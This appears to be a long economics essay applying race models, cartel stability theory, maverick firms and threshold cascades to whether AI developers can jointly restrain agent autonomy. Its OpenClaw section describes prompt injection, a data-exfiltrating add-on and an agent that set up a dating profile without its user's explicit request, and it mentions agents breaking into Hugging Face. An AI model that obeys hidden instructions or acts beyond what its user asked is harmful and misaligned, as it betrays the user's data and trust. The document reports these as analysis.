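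The first cut-off is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down to the speed of safety research. The second is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival doesn't. If the danger to their profits is below the first cut-off, the firms would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. The rest of society may have much more to lose than those profits, so firms acting in their own interest could still slow down far too late.

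In the middle range, restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a cheating firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long enough delay can make restraint impossible. Above the second cut-off, restraint is possible however long the delay.

Their theorem covers two firms, and adding more might make the race safer or less safe. If every extra rival reduced a firm's profits at rate β, the growth from racing together would fall from α − β to α − (n − 1)β. With α at 2, β at 0.5 and g at 0.5, the first cut-off would fall from 0.75 for two firms to 0 for five. Racing would then be so unprofitable that all five firms would prefer to hold back together even if the danger were slight. But this rough extension assumes that every firm sees a defection immediately and responds by racing,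 which is less plausible for five firms than for two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, reports that its main result also holds with more than two players.

### From races to the market for agents

A race to superintelligence may have a single winner, but companies that sell AI agents can share the market. One might lead in coding while another leads in customer service. A company that comes second then loses less, and in *Racing to the Precipice* lower stakes of this kind make teams more careful.

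The repeated game suggests that a smaller prize may not be enough to make companies hold back. If the final prize were 20 points instead of 100, two companies would need a maximum risk of 0.54 to hold back, slightly more than the original 0.52, because unsafe play also earns more in every round. Deploying agents is more like playing those rounds than winning the final prize, because a company that removes an approval step can attract customers next month without ever winning a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which profits arrive continuously, therefore fits the market for agents better than the models with a finish line.

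The models also differ in who suffers from carelessness. In the repeated game, an unsafe winner can lose only its own earnings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company bore some of the consequences. People in the experiment played unsafe more than half the time, and a developer that expects others to bear part of the harm has less reason to be careful than they did.

In the other models, a disaster hurts everyone, but only one racer's system can cause it. These models therefore probably understate the danger of extra rivals in a market where every company deploys its agents. In the first row of the table for *Racing to the Precipice*, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.8, so the winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If all five released their systems at that safety level, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster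 would be 67 percent.

It is harder to say whether companies should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities usually increases the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they can use what they know only to judge how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages the rival from doing so. Companies can tighten or loosen an agent's permissions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

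However, both papers are about seeing a rival's capability, and a rival's safety effort is usually harder to see. Players in the repeated game saw every unsafe move and could respond in the next round, whereas AI companies can keep quiet about how much freedom they give their agents.

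## How many firms can sustain an agreement to hold back?

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to charge more, or produce less, than they would separately. Every member earns more if they all keep the agreement, but a single member earns even more by breaking it while the others keep it. AI developers who agree to limit their agents' autonomy are in the same position if a developer gains by defecting, which in the four-payoff model means that d, the payoff from deploying alone, exceeds V, the payoff when everyone holds back. Trust can't sustain restraint in that case, because the model's actors choose only once. Members of a cartel choose again every month, so a firm that cheats today can lose money later as a result.

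### How patient the members must be

A firm's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff one period from now. With a δ of 0.9, a firm treats 100 next year as worth 90 today. Suppose everyone holds back until somebody deploys, and then everyone deploys for good. An actor that always holds back gets V + δV + δ²V and so on, which adds up to V/(1 − δ). An actor that breaks the agreement gets d once and 0 in every later period. Holding back is at least as good when

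δ ≥ (d − V) / d.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight actors must give to future gains for the agreement to be worth keeping. In the earlier example of ten actors, a single actor with a V of 10 and a d of 11 was enough to make everybody deploy. If that actor faced the same choice every year, a discount factor of only 0.09 would keep it from deploying.

Suppose n firms sell the same product, compete on price and split a cartel profit of π equally, so each gets π/n. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns almost π, until the others match it and nobody earns anything. Putting V = π/n and d = π into the formula gives a critical value of 1 − 1/n. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that an extra member makes the agreement harder to sustain because each firm has a smaller share to protect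 and more customers to take from its rivals.

In quantity competition, firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. A cheater then wins only part of the market, and still earns some profit, P, after the others retaliate. The condition becomes δ ≥ (d − V)/(d − P). Let the price fall by 1 for each extra unit sold, and let A be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of a unit. Then

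- V = A²/(4n)
- d = A²(n + 1)²/(16n²)
- P = A²/(n + 1)²

and the critical value is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1). With three firms and A = 12, each earns 12 in the cartel, 16 by cheating and 9 afterwards, so the critical value is 4/7.

| Firms | Critical value, price competition | Critical value, quantity competition | Highest interest rate per period at which a price cartel holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 100% |
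| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 11% |

These values are easier to reach than they look. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a δ of 0.91, which is enough to sustain a price cartel of ten firms even if the others take a year to react to cheating. In some problems, the number of participants makes no difference. In a model of countries cutting pollution, published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, the critical value is 0.5 however many countries take part, because the gain from one period of cheating always equals the loss in each later period.

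So the number of firms alone rarely makes an agreement impossible. But an agreement that could last may still never form. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms may compete in every period as if it were the last, even when they could all do better by holding back.

### Staying outside

The formulas above assume that every firm belongs to the agreement. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that some firms stay out of. In the model, members cut production to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price, so outsiders always earn more than members. A cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

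The next table works through their numerical example for an industry of five identical firms, with profits multiplied by 1,000.

| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

Only the three-member cartel is stable. If a member left, the price would fall and that firm's profit would drop from 137 to 136. If an outsider joined, its profit would drop from 151 to 149. All five firms would prefer a cartel of five to a cartel of three, but any one of them could then leave and earn 177 instead of 167.

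d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite. In their example it has three members in any industry of four or more firms, so it matters less and less as the industry grows. In an industry of 100 firms, joining together would raise the three members' profits by about 0.02 percent. They leave open whether other cost and demand curves would give the same result, and Posada finds that outsiders don't necessarily get a free ride when the firms sell different products.

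An AI developer outside an agreement on autonomy would enjoy both the lower risk of accidents and the customers that the members turn away.

### Small treaties and shallow ones

Like cartels, treaties between countries have no outside authority to enforce them. Barrett (1994) found in two different models that environmental treaties, which must be self-enforcing, achieve little when many countries share the resource.

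One of the two models is a repeated game in which threats have to be believable. The formulas for critical discount factors assume that everyone punishes a breach forever. But once a country has cheated, the others are worse off without the treaty, so they would rather negotiate a new one than keep punishing. A country that expects this has less to fear from cheating. The treaty must therefore rely on milder punishments that the others would carry out, and these deter cheating only in some cases.

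FAO shows how this limits the size of a treaty, using a simulation in which rich countries pay poorer ones to protect wildlife. Conservation gets cheaper with each row of the table.

| Gain from full cooperation among 20 countries | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1,823 | 3 |
| 124 | 7 |
| 1.7 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 71 |

When conservation costs very little, countries do nearly all of it without a treaty, so a large treaty is easy to sustain but achieves almost nothing. When cooperation would bring the largest gains, only three countries can sustain it. *A Theory of International Co-operation* similarly concludes that three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members, as an example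 of a small group succeeding.

Other economists dispute how general this result is. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that the pessimistic consensus came from a few convenient equations, and they identify conditions under which a stable coalition can be large even when the possible gains are large. Finus (2004) observes in *Modesty pays* that the standard model can't explain why nearly every country joined some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In the model from *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), members cooperate only partly, and a coalition that starts small can grow large. But there is a trade-off between narrow, lasting agreements that require a lot of their members and broad agreements that require little.

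AI developers would face much the same choice. They could probably all agree to a limit on autonomy close to what each had already planned. A limit strict enough to lose them customers might attract only two or three firms, but it would restrain each of them more.

### Two, four and six in experiments

In 1973 the German economist Reinhard Selten published a model of imperfect competition "where 4 are few and 6 are many". Firms in the model first decide whether to take part in bargaining over production quotas, and any quotas they agree on are binding. All firms take part when there are four or fewer, but when there are six or more, each does better by staying out while the others form a cartel. Since no firm can break its quota, this result comes from the incentive to stay out rather than from cheating.

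The dividing line is usually lower in laboratory experiments. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people choose how much competing firms would produce. They found more collusion with two firms than with four, according to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a review of this research. The review also describes an experiment by Fonseca and colleagues in which players who couldn't communicate colluded more as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two and three firms is less certain. One study found more collusion with two, but the effect wasn't significant among the managers in its sample.

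Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether groups of four only need more time to learn to collude, using markets that ran for 1,200 periods. The two-firm markets became more and more collusive over that time. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and on average they produced more than they would have if each firm had maximised its own profit in every period.

According to the formulas, four firms competing on quantity should be able to sustain an agreement with a discount factor of 0.61, hardly more than the 0.53 that two firms need. In the experiments, cooperation drops much more sharply than this small difference suggests, so four players probably have trouble reaching an understanding rather than lacking a reason to keep one. That trouble would matter less for AI companies, whose executives can talk to each other, than for players who only see numbers on a screen.

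### How real cartels end

Real cartels have often been larger than the experiments suggest. Connor (2011) found that cartels with no known third party helping them had 4.7 members on average, while those with such help had 15.5. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed dozens of studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and also found many successful cartels in industries with many firms, but nearly all of these relied on a trade association. The association can collect sales figures and report them to members, so no firm has to monitor all its rivals itself.

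Cartels in the large samples lasted between 3.7 and 10 years on average. The longest average came from Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support. In most of the samples, about half of the cartels broke up within five years, while between 12 and 37 percent lasted ten years or more. A cartel in aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990, because a major producer refused to raise its prices. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

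These figures come mostly from cartels that prosecutors caught, or that were legal and left records. Nobody knows whether undiscovered cartels were larger or lasted longer. Firms that never managed to agree don't appear in the samples, so the figures can't show how often groups of a given size succeed when they try to reach an agreement.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating only occasionally ended cartels. More often, cartels ended because outsiders entered the market or members couldn't agree on how to adjust their bargain when conditions changed. Cheating can still threaten a cartel. The cartels that lasted had invested in ways for members to watch each other, such as selling through a joint agency, and those that couldn't do so may have failed early or never formed.

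Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels which punished suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to. Punishment may cause the collapse or just be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble. Changes in a firm's own discount rate affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates didn't, so a member that urgently needs money may be a bigger threat than a general rise in impatience.

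The need to renegotiate is probably the more serious problem for AI developers. Steel and cement change slowly, but a limit on what agents may do could be out of date after one new generation of models. The members would have to renegotiate several times a year, and each time one of them might decide that the new terms favored its rivals.

### What can do as much damage as another member

Going from two firms to three raises the critical value in price competition from 0.50 to 0.67. Ivaldi and colleagues give formulas for other influences on a two-firm cartel, so we can calculate how large each would have to be to have the same effect.

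| Influence | Size that raises the critical value from 0.50 to 0.67 |
|---|---|
| An outsider enters for a period and competes away the profit | 50% chance each period |
| Bad luck that looks like cheating | 25% chance each period |
| An innovation drives out the existing firms | 25% chance each period |
| Unequal costs | A gap equal to 25% of the cheaper firm's margin |
| Unequal capacity, where the smaller firm can't supply everyone | The larger firm has twice the smaller one's capacity |
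| Slower response to a breach | 1.7 periods instead of 1 |
| A shrinking market | 25% smaller each period |

Several of these seem quite likely in AI. Unequal costs make an agreement harder to sustain because a price war hurts the lower-cost firm less, and a developer with much better agents than its rivals would similarly lose less if everyone deployed. Entry is almost certain if an open-weight developer outside the agreement can publish a comparable model within four to seven months. As the chance of entry approaches 100 percent, the critical value approaches 1, because the profit the members are protecting will disappear whether or not they cheat.

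Growth should make an agreement easier to sustain, since future profits are worth more in a growing market. If profits grew by 50 percent a year, the critical value for three firms would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. But growth also attracts competitors. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* presents a model in which growth can undermine a cartel before a newcomer enters, because the member firms know that entry is coming and breaking the agreement early becomes more attractive.

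The size and timing of orders also affect whether an agreement holds. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Bulk buying made each auction worth more and the next one further away, so suppliers were more tempted to undercut each other. An army or a national health service that chose a single supplier of AI agents for several years would tempt developers to abandon restraint in the same way, though it might not intend to.

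### When nobody can see who cheated

Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel might cope when members can't observe each other. In Ivaldi and colleagues' simplified version, each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or a rival undercut it.

If the firms forgave every bad period, each of them could cheat and blame the market. So, on this theory, they have to start a price war after every bad period to keep the cartel together, even if nobody cheated. The war must last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then the firms return to the cartel price.

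Let μ be the chance that a period is bad even though nobody has cheated. Extending the same steps to n firms gives (1 − 1/n)/(1 − μ) as the lowest discount factor that can sustain the cartel. With μ at 20 percent, this is 0.63 for two firms, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for four. Five or more firms can't sustain a cartel however patient they are. The combination of poor visibility and many firms therefore makes a cartel much harder to sustain than either does alone.

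An agreement to restrain the AI agents that developers use internally would be hard to police, because rivals who see a developer's research speed up can't tell whether less restrained agents are the reason. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because it is hard to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. An agreement about agents that developers sell would be easier to police, since any competitor can buy one and see when it asks for approval.

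### An agreement that a belief can break

Suppose three developers agree to sell only agents that ask a person for approval before taking risky steps. Together they earn 90 a year from these agents, or 30 each. A developer that removes the approvals takes the whole 90 for a year. The other two then remove them too, and competition eliminates the profit. If each developer has a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30/(1 − 0.9), or 300, to each of them, compared with 90 for breaking it.

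Then all three developers come to believe there is a 30 percent chance each year that one of them will gain a decisive lead and end the contest. A payoff next year now counts only if the contest is still going on, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, which is below the critical value of 0.67. Keeping the agreement is worth 30/(1 − 0.63), or 81, so each developer does better by taking the 90.

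With a 20 percent chance that the race ends, the weight would be 0.72 and the agreement would hold, because holding back would be worth 107 and defecting 90. The agreement fails once that chance exceeds about 26 percent. Rao (2015), in *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly*, derives the same condition for any number of firms in a market that may close. A developer that wrongly expects the race to end soon has the same reason to defect as one that is right.

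This example leaves out the value of winning, because it assumes that breaking the agreement doesn't change a developer's chance of winning. But a developer might hope that unsupervised agents would speed up its research. In the case with a 20 percent chance, keeping the agreement is worth 17 more than breaking it. If breaking it would make a developer ten percentage points more likely to win next year, a prize worth more than about 190 would make breaking it the better choice. That is a little over two years' profit from the whole market, and people who expect a decisive lead usually expect it to be worth far more.

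Faster detection makes an agreement easier to sustain. If the other firms notice a breach and respond within six months, the defector collects its extra profit for at most half a year. Even with a 30 percent chance that the race ends each year, the weight on the period after the response would be 0.79, and the three-firm agreement would hold. It would fail only if the response took longer than about ten and a half months.

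### Where AI developers differ from a cartel

Cartel members who punish a defector lose money for a while. AI developers who punish a defector by loosening the restraints on their own agents also expose themselves and everyone else to the danger they had agreed to avoid. The more dangerous they think agents are, the less believable this threat is. They could choose a narrower punishment, such as cutting the price of their supervised agents to win back customers from the defector. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a similar case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival.

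Some breaches of restraint are also permanent, whereas a price war can end. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss firms that agree not to build factories. Such an agreement is impossible when demand is constant and factories last for ever, because rivals cannot undo a factory once it is built. Publishing a model's weights is just as irreversible. But models go out of date quickly, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that irreversible steps matter less when capacity wears out fast or demand grows fast, because firms keep having to make new decisions. A developer that published one model too early could still be hurt by its rivals' response when the next one was ready.

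Developers would have two advantages over cartels in sustaining an agreement. Most cartels have to hide from antitrust authorities, but a safety agreement could be public if the law allowed it, and outside inspectors could check compliance as trade associations do for some cartels. A cartel's customers also want it to fail, while many buyers of AI agents would have a reason to want a safety agreement to last, because a serious accident would hurt them too.

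Finally, the benefit of holding back AI agents is harder to see than a cartel's extra profit, which appears in its members' accounts every month. The benefit is mostly in avoiding accidents with the agents, and a developer that has never seen such an accident may conclude that it was giving up customers for nothing.

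## Which actors are most likely to break ranks?

The formulas for cartels mostly assume identical members, but one member usually wants the agreement less than the others. Competition economists call such a firm a maverick. If AI developers tried to agree on restraint, the maverick among them would determine how strict the agreement could be.

### The firm that sets the limit

Suppose five developers discuss how long to delay a new kind of agent. The longest delays they would each keep to are 12, 10, 9, 8 and 3 months, so the longest delay all five would keep to is 3 months.

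Baker's *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (2002) argues that merger law should pay special attention to the firm in the fifth developer's position. Baker and Shapiro (2007) define a maverick as a firm that is nearly indifferent between coordinating and cheating, while the others strongly prefer to coordinate. Even if the maverick never cheats, it limits how strictly the others can coordinate, because they know it would reject stricter terms.

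Baker illustrates his argument with the US passenger airline industry, where Northwest Airlines was a well-known holdout. The Los Angeles Times article *Northwest Spoiling Bids to Hike Air Fares* describes four attempts by several major airlines, starting in April 2002, to raise leisure fares by $20 per round trip. Each time, they withdrew the increase when Northwest refused to match it. The industry was losing millions of dollars a day, but Northwest believed higher list prices would only provoke rivals into holding sales. A consultant added that Northwest's reputation for poor service kept it from charging as much as American or United.

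Northwest could do this because it was the fourth-largest US airline. American Trans Air, the tenth-largest, cut its business fares at about the same time but lacked the market power to make others follow.

US merger guidelines have mentioned mavericks since 1992. According to Locke Lord's *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, the 2023 version allows the agencies to conclude that a merger materially increases the risk of coordination if any one of three primary factors is present: the elimination of a maverick, a highly concentrated market, or past attempts to coordinate.

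### Why mavericks are hard to identify in advance

Baker and Shapiro say investigators can find a maverick by looking at which firm has blocked coordination before, how each firm responded to an outside shock, or features that would make a firm prefer lower prices.

Past behaviour can be a misleading guide to which actors will break ranks. Aviation Week's *Northwest Airlines* reports that the airline blocked a 4 percent rise in leisure fares six times in four months and then raised its own fares by 4 percent. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that in August 1998 all the major carriers followed a fare rise by Northwest, which then withdrew it.

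An actor's features can also mislead about whether it will break ranks. Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel (2020) point out in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* that not every industry has a maverick, even though every industry has a firm with the lowest costs. In their model, a small firm with low costs chooses whether to cooperate with a large rival. If it acts alone, it sells everything it can produce, and the large firm sets the price for the remaining customers. If they cooperate, they maximise their joint profit and split it according to output.

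Suppose the highest price any customer would pay is 100, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. A unit costs the large firm 40 and the small firm 35.

| Small firm's capacity | Its profit acting alone | Its profit cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.5 | 91.5 |
| 7.5 | 234.4 | 234.4 |
| 15 | 412.5 | 487.5 |

At a capacity of 3, the small firm barely affects the price, so it does better alone. At 15, its output lowers the price so much that it would rather cooperate. The firm stops being a maverick as it grows, even though its costs stay the same. An AI developer short of computing power might change in a similar way as it gains more. An open-weight developer might not, because its users can supply their own computers, so its capacity hardly limits its reach.

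Experts also disagree about particular firms. The US Justice Department opposed AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile partly because it considered T-Mobile a maverick. Truth on the Market's *There's always a reason to block a merger* (2019) objects that T-Mobile lagged behind its rivals in introducing 4G and was just selling a worse product at a lower price. Lang's *The Maverick Theory* recounts one US court's warning that the maverick label can amount to "little more than a game of semantic gotcha".

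*The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions* (Bromfield and Olczak, 2018) examined 274 European merger cases that had raised competition concerns. In 22 of them, the Commission considered whether there was a maverick, and it found one in only five. Those five firms had an average market share of about 9 percent. *Alive and Kicking*, a review of 75 US merger decisions, found that allegations of maverick conduct added little to the analysis.

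When nobody can identify the maverick, Baker and Shapiro use the number of firms to estimate the chance that a merger involves it. If two of four firms merge at random, the chance is 50 percent. With ten firms, it is 20 percent.

### Traits that make defection more tempting

The payoff model from earlier suggests seven traits to look for in AI developers. In that model, V is what an actor gets if everyone holds back, and d is what it gets by deploying alone.

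| Trait | Why it makes defection more tempting |
|---|---|
| Trailing the leaders | A general pause would preserve the leaders' advantage, so V is lower |
| Little reputation or revenue to lose | An accident would cost the actor less, so d is higher |
| Spare capacity, such as idle chips | The actor can serve its rivals' customers at once, so d is higher |
| A different business model | An actor that earns its money from advertising or hardware, or publishes its models to attract users, loses less if competition destroys the profit from selling agents |
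| State backing | A government may cover losses if rivals retaliate, or may want the technology for military reasons |
| A lower estimate of the danger | The actor sees less benefit in everyone holding back, so V is lower |
| Limited liability for harm | Other people pay for accidents, so d is higher |

Several traits that make an actor likely to break ranks can also restrain it. A firm with little revenue may not survive a single lawsuit, and a government that pays for a developer's research can order the developer to stop.

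### ChatGPT and the company that waited

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, the year before, but let only a limited number of people try it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that December that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced Google's revenue from search and related advertising, which was about $162 billion in 2022. Google's managers nevertheless declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

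OpenAI had two of the seven traits, since it had little revenue to lose and no search advertising to protect. But its models were among the best in the world, so it wasn't trailing. It also lacked spare capacity and often turned users away in ChatGPT's first weeks.

Anthropic was in much the same position and made the opposite choice. It was younger and smaller than OpenAI, and had finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. It held the model back until March 2023, partly because it did not want to start a race. Judged only by size, revenue and business model, both companies would have been expected to release. They may have differed in how they judged the danger, which is the hardest trait for outsiders to observe.

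ChatGPT could only answer questions when it was released, so its release is a precedent for breaking ranks by releasing a product rather than by giving an agent more autonomy.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an open-source agent called Warelay on 24 November 2025 and had renamed it OpenClaw by the end of January. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Discord, and relies on an outside model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and people had made 47,700 copies to modify. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but few projects attract so many in three months.

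To be useful, OpenClaw needs access to things like a person's email, calendar and files. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or web page and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw add-on and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere. A student discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches without his explicit request. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for people who didn't know how to use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the computer.

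Larger companies responded quickly to OpenClaw. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a foundation took over the project. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own OpenClaw-based product internally. China's national government restricted OpenClaw's use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments offered support to businesses building on it.

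OpenClaw fits the traits better than ChatGPT does. Its developer had no large business to protect and gave the software away under a licence that disclaims liability. But the traits can't explain why it succeeded when it did. AutoGPT, another open-source agent begun by one developer, became nearly as famous in the spring of 2023 but was too unreliable for most real work. By late 2025 OpenClaw could run on much better models, so the least restrained actor depended on capability that more cautious frontier developers had built and were selling.

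### An open-weight developer and a company that declined to slow down

Z.ai, the open-weight developer behind GLM-5.2, has several of these traits. Its models trail the best closed ones by some months, and state-owned investors from several Chinese cities put money into the company in 2025. A trailing developer gives up less by publishing a model, since many customers would have paid for a better closed one instead. But it is also unlikely to reach a new level of capability first, so by publishing a model, Z.ai mainly changes who can control a capability that is already on sale.

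Meta openly resisted calls for a slowdown. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on selling agents than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Its best model was slightly behind theirs in May 2026. It also owns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular alongside OpenClaw.

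Yet Meta has a great deal of revenue and reputation to lose, and Zuckerberg pointed out that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief scientist had also signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July. Refusing to support a common limit is different from deploying beyond it, and Meta showed restraint by delaying Muse. But because of that refusal, its rivals can't count on Meta to wait with them next time.

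### Leaders break ranks too

A developer with the best model can offer something no rival can match for months, so it may gain more than anyone else by deploying alone. It may also lose less when the others respond. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year by holding back and 12 in the year they defect. Once everyone has deployed, the leader would still earn 5 a year, while the weaker developer would earn nothing. By the cartel formula, the leader needs a discount factor of at least 2/7, or 0.29, to keep the agreement. The weaker developer needs only 2/12, or 0.17, so the leader is more easily tempted to defect.

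Race models often predict that actors who are behind are more likely to break ranks, since a leader has more room to be careful. But the experiment on falling behind found only weak evidence that people behave this way.

Anthropic is a clear example of a leader loosening restraint. Claude Code was already one of the most widely used coding agents when Anthropic let it work by default without asking for approval at each step. OpenAI in 2022 is harder to classify because it led in technology but was a newcomer in business. OpenClaw and Z.ai were outsiders in both.

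In this handful of cases, leaders and outsiders broke ranks about equally often. Leaders were first to offer a new capability or a looser default in products they still controlled, while outsiders released software or models that nobody could take back.

These cases can't show which kind of defector is more common, because all of them became famous afterward. Small developers who held back left little trace, and so did those who released something reckless that nobody used. The most common kind of defector may also not be the kind most likely to defect. Suppose there are 1,000 small developers, each with a 1 percent chance of defecting in a year, and five frontier developers, each with a 40 percent chance. On average, ten small developers and two frontier developers would defect, so most defectors would be small even though each frontier developer was 40 times more likely to defect.

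### Removing a maverick

If the maverick, which would wait only three months, left the market, the other four developers could agree to wait eight. But if the next least willing developer would wait only four months, removing the maverick would gain just one month. So the benefit depends on the gap between the maverick and the next least willing developer. Outsiders would find it even harder to measure that gap than to identify the maverick.

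If a regulator banned the least restrained developer's agents, the next least restrained developer might also become less willing to limit its own. Customers would look for a replacement, and the developer best placed to serve them would have more to gain by loosening its limits.

Competition authorities want mavericks to survive, so when a merger removes one, they have sometimes hoped another firm would take over its role. When T-Mobile bought the Austrian mobile company tele.ring, the European Commission expected a smaller rival, Hutchison 3G, to price as aggressively as tele.ring had. The US Justice Department expected Dish to become the new maverick after T-Mobile merged with Sprint, but Kwoka and colleagues note that the department didn't explain how the role would pass to Dish. In August 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T, so the role does not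 always pass to the firm regulators expect.

Sometimes nobody fully replaces a maverick. Advantage Fares, a US Airways programme of discounts on connecting flights, ended after the airline merged with American Airlines. Kim and Park (2021), in *Examining the Coordinated Effects of the AA/USAir Merger*, found that other airlines then substantially raised their connecting fares on routes where US Airways had been dominant. Replacement is slow because an airline needs aircraft and airport slots to take over a rival's role.

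OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger did not take OpenClaw, an AI scaffold, off the market, because the code was already public and the foundation kept developing it. Even if the foundation had closed, anyone with a copy could have continued the work. Buying a company that trains its own models might have a more lasting effect, since a replacement would need chips, data and skilled researchers, far more than a new scaffold needs. But if the company had already published its weights, its new owner could restrain only its later models.

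## When does one defection spread through an industry?

Several larger companies soon began building on OpenClaw, while OpenAI had not copied Comet's looser approvals by the end of 2025. Whether an actor follows a defector depends on its adoption threshold, the share of others that must have adopted something before that actor does. A cascade is a run of adoptions in which each one triggers the next.

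### One threshold in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

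If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would probably report a lone troublemaker instead of a mob.

More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

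and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. The distribution of thresholds therefore matters far more than the average.

Chance matters a great deal in a small industry. Suppose each of five developers will deploy once a certain number of the others have, and that this threshold is independently and equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. There is a 33 percent chance that nobody deploys, because no developer has a threshold of 0, and a 41 percent chance that all five do. Five developers who all deploy could easily have been as cautious on average as five who held back, so their deployment doesn't show that they never cared about safety.

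Real cascades may be less fragile than the one in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, a single person who joins by mistake makes two rioters, and the cascade continues to 100. A developer that misjudges and loosens the restraints on its agents could likewise continue a cascade that would otherwise have stopped.

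### Three reasons to follow

Thresholds describe when an actor follows others but not why. A company may follow its rivals because it is losing customers to them, because the technology has become more useful as others adopted it, or because it takes their adoption as evidence that the technology works.

Losing customers does not necessarily cause a cascade. The table covers two firms that compete on quantity, as in the cartel example with A = 12, and can use a technology that cuts the cost of each unit by 3. It shows one firm's profit before that firm pays for the technology.

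| | Rival hasn't adopted | Rival has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't adopt | 16 | 9 |
| Firm adopts | 36 | 25 |
| Gain from adopting | 20 | 16 |

The rival's adoption hurts the firm but also gives it less reason to adopt, because the savings would now apply to a smaller market. If the technology cost 18 to install, one firm would adopt and the other would not.

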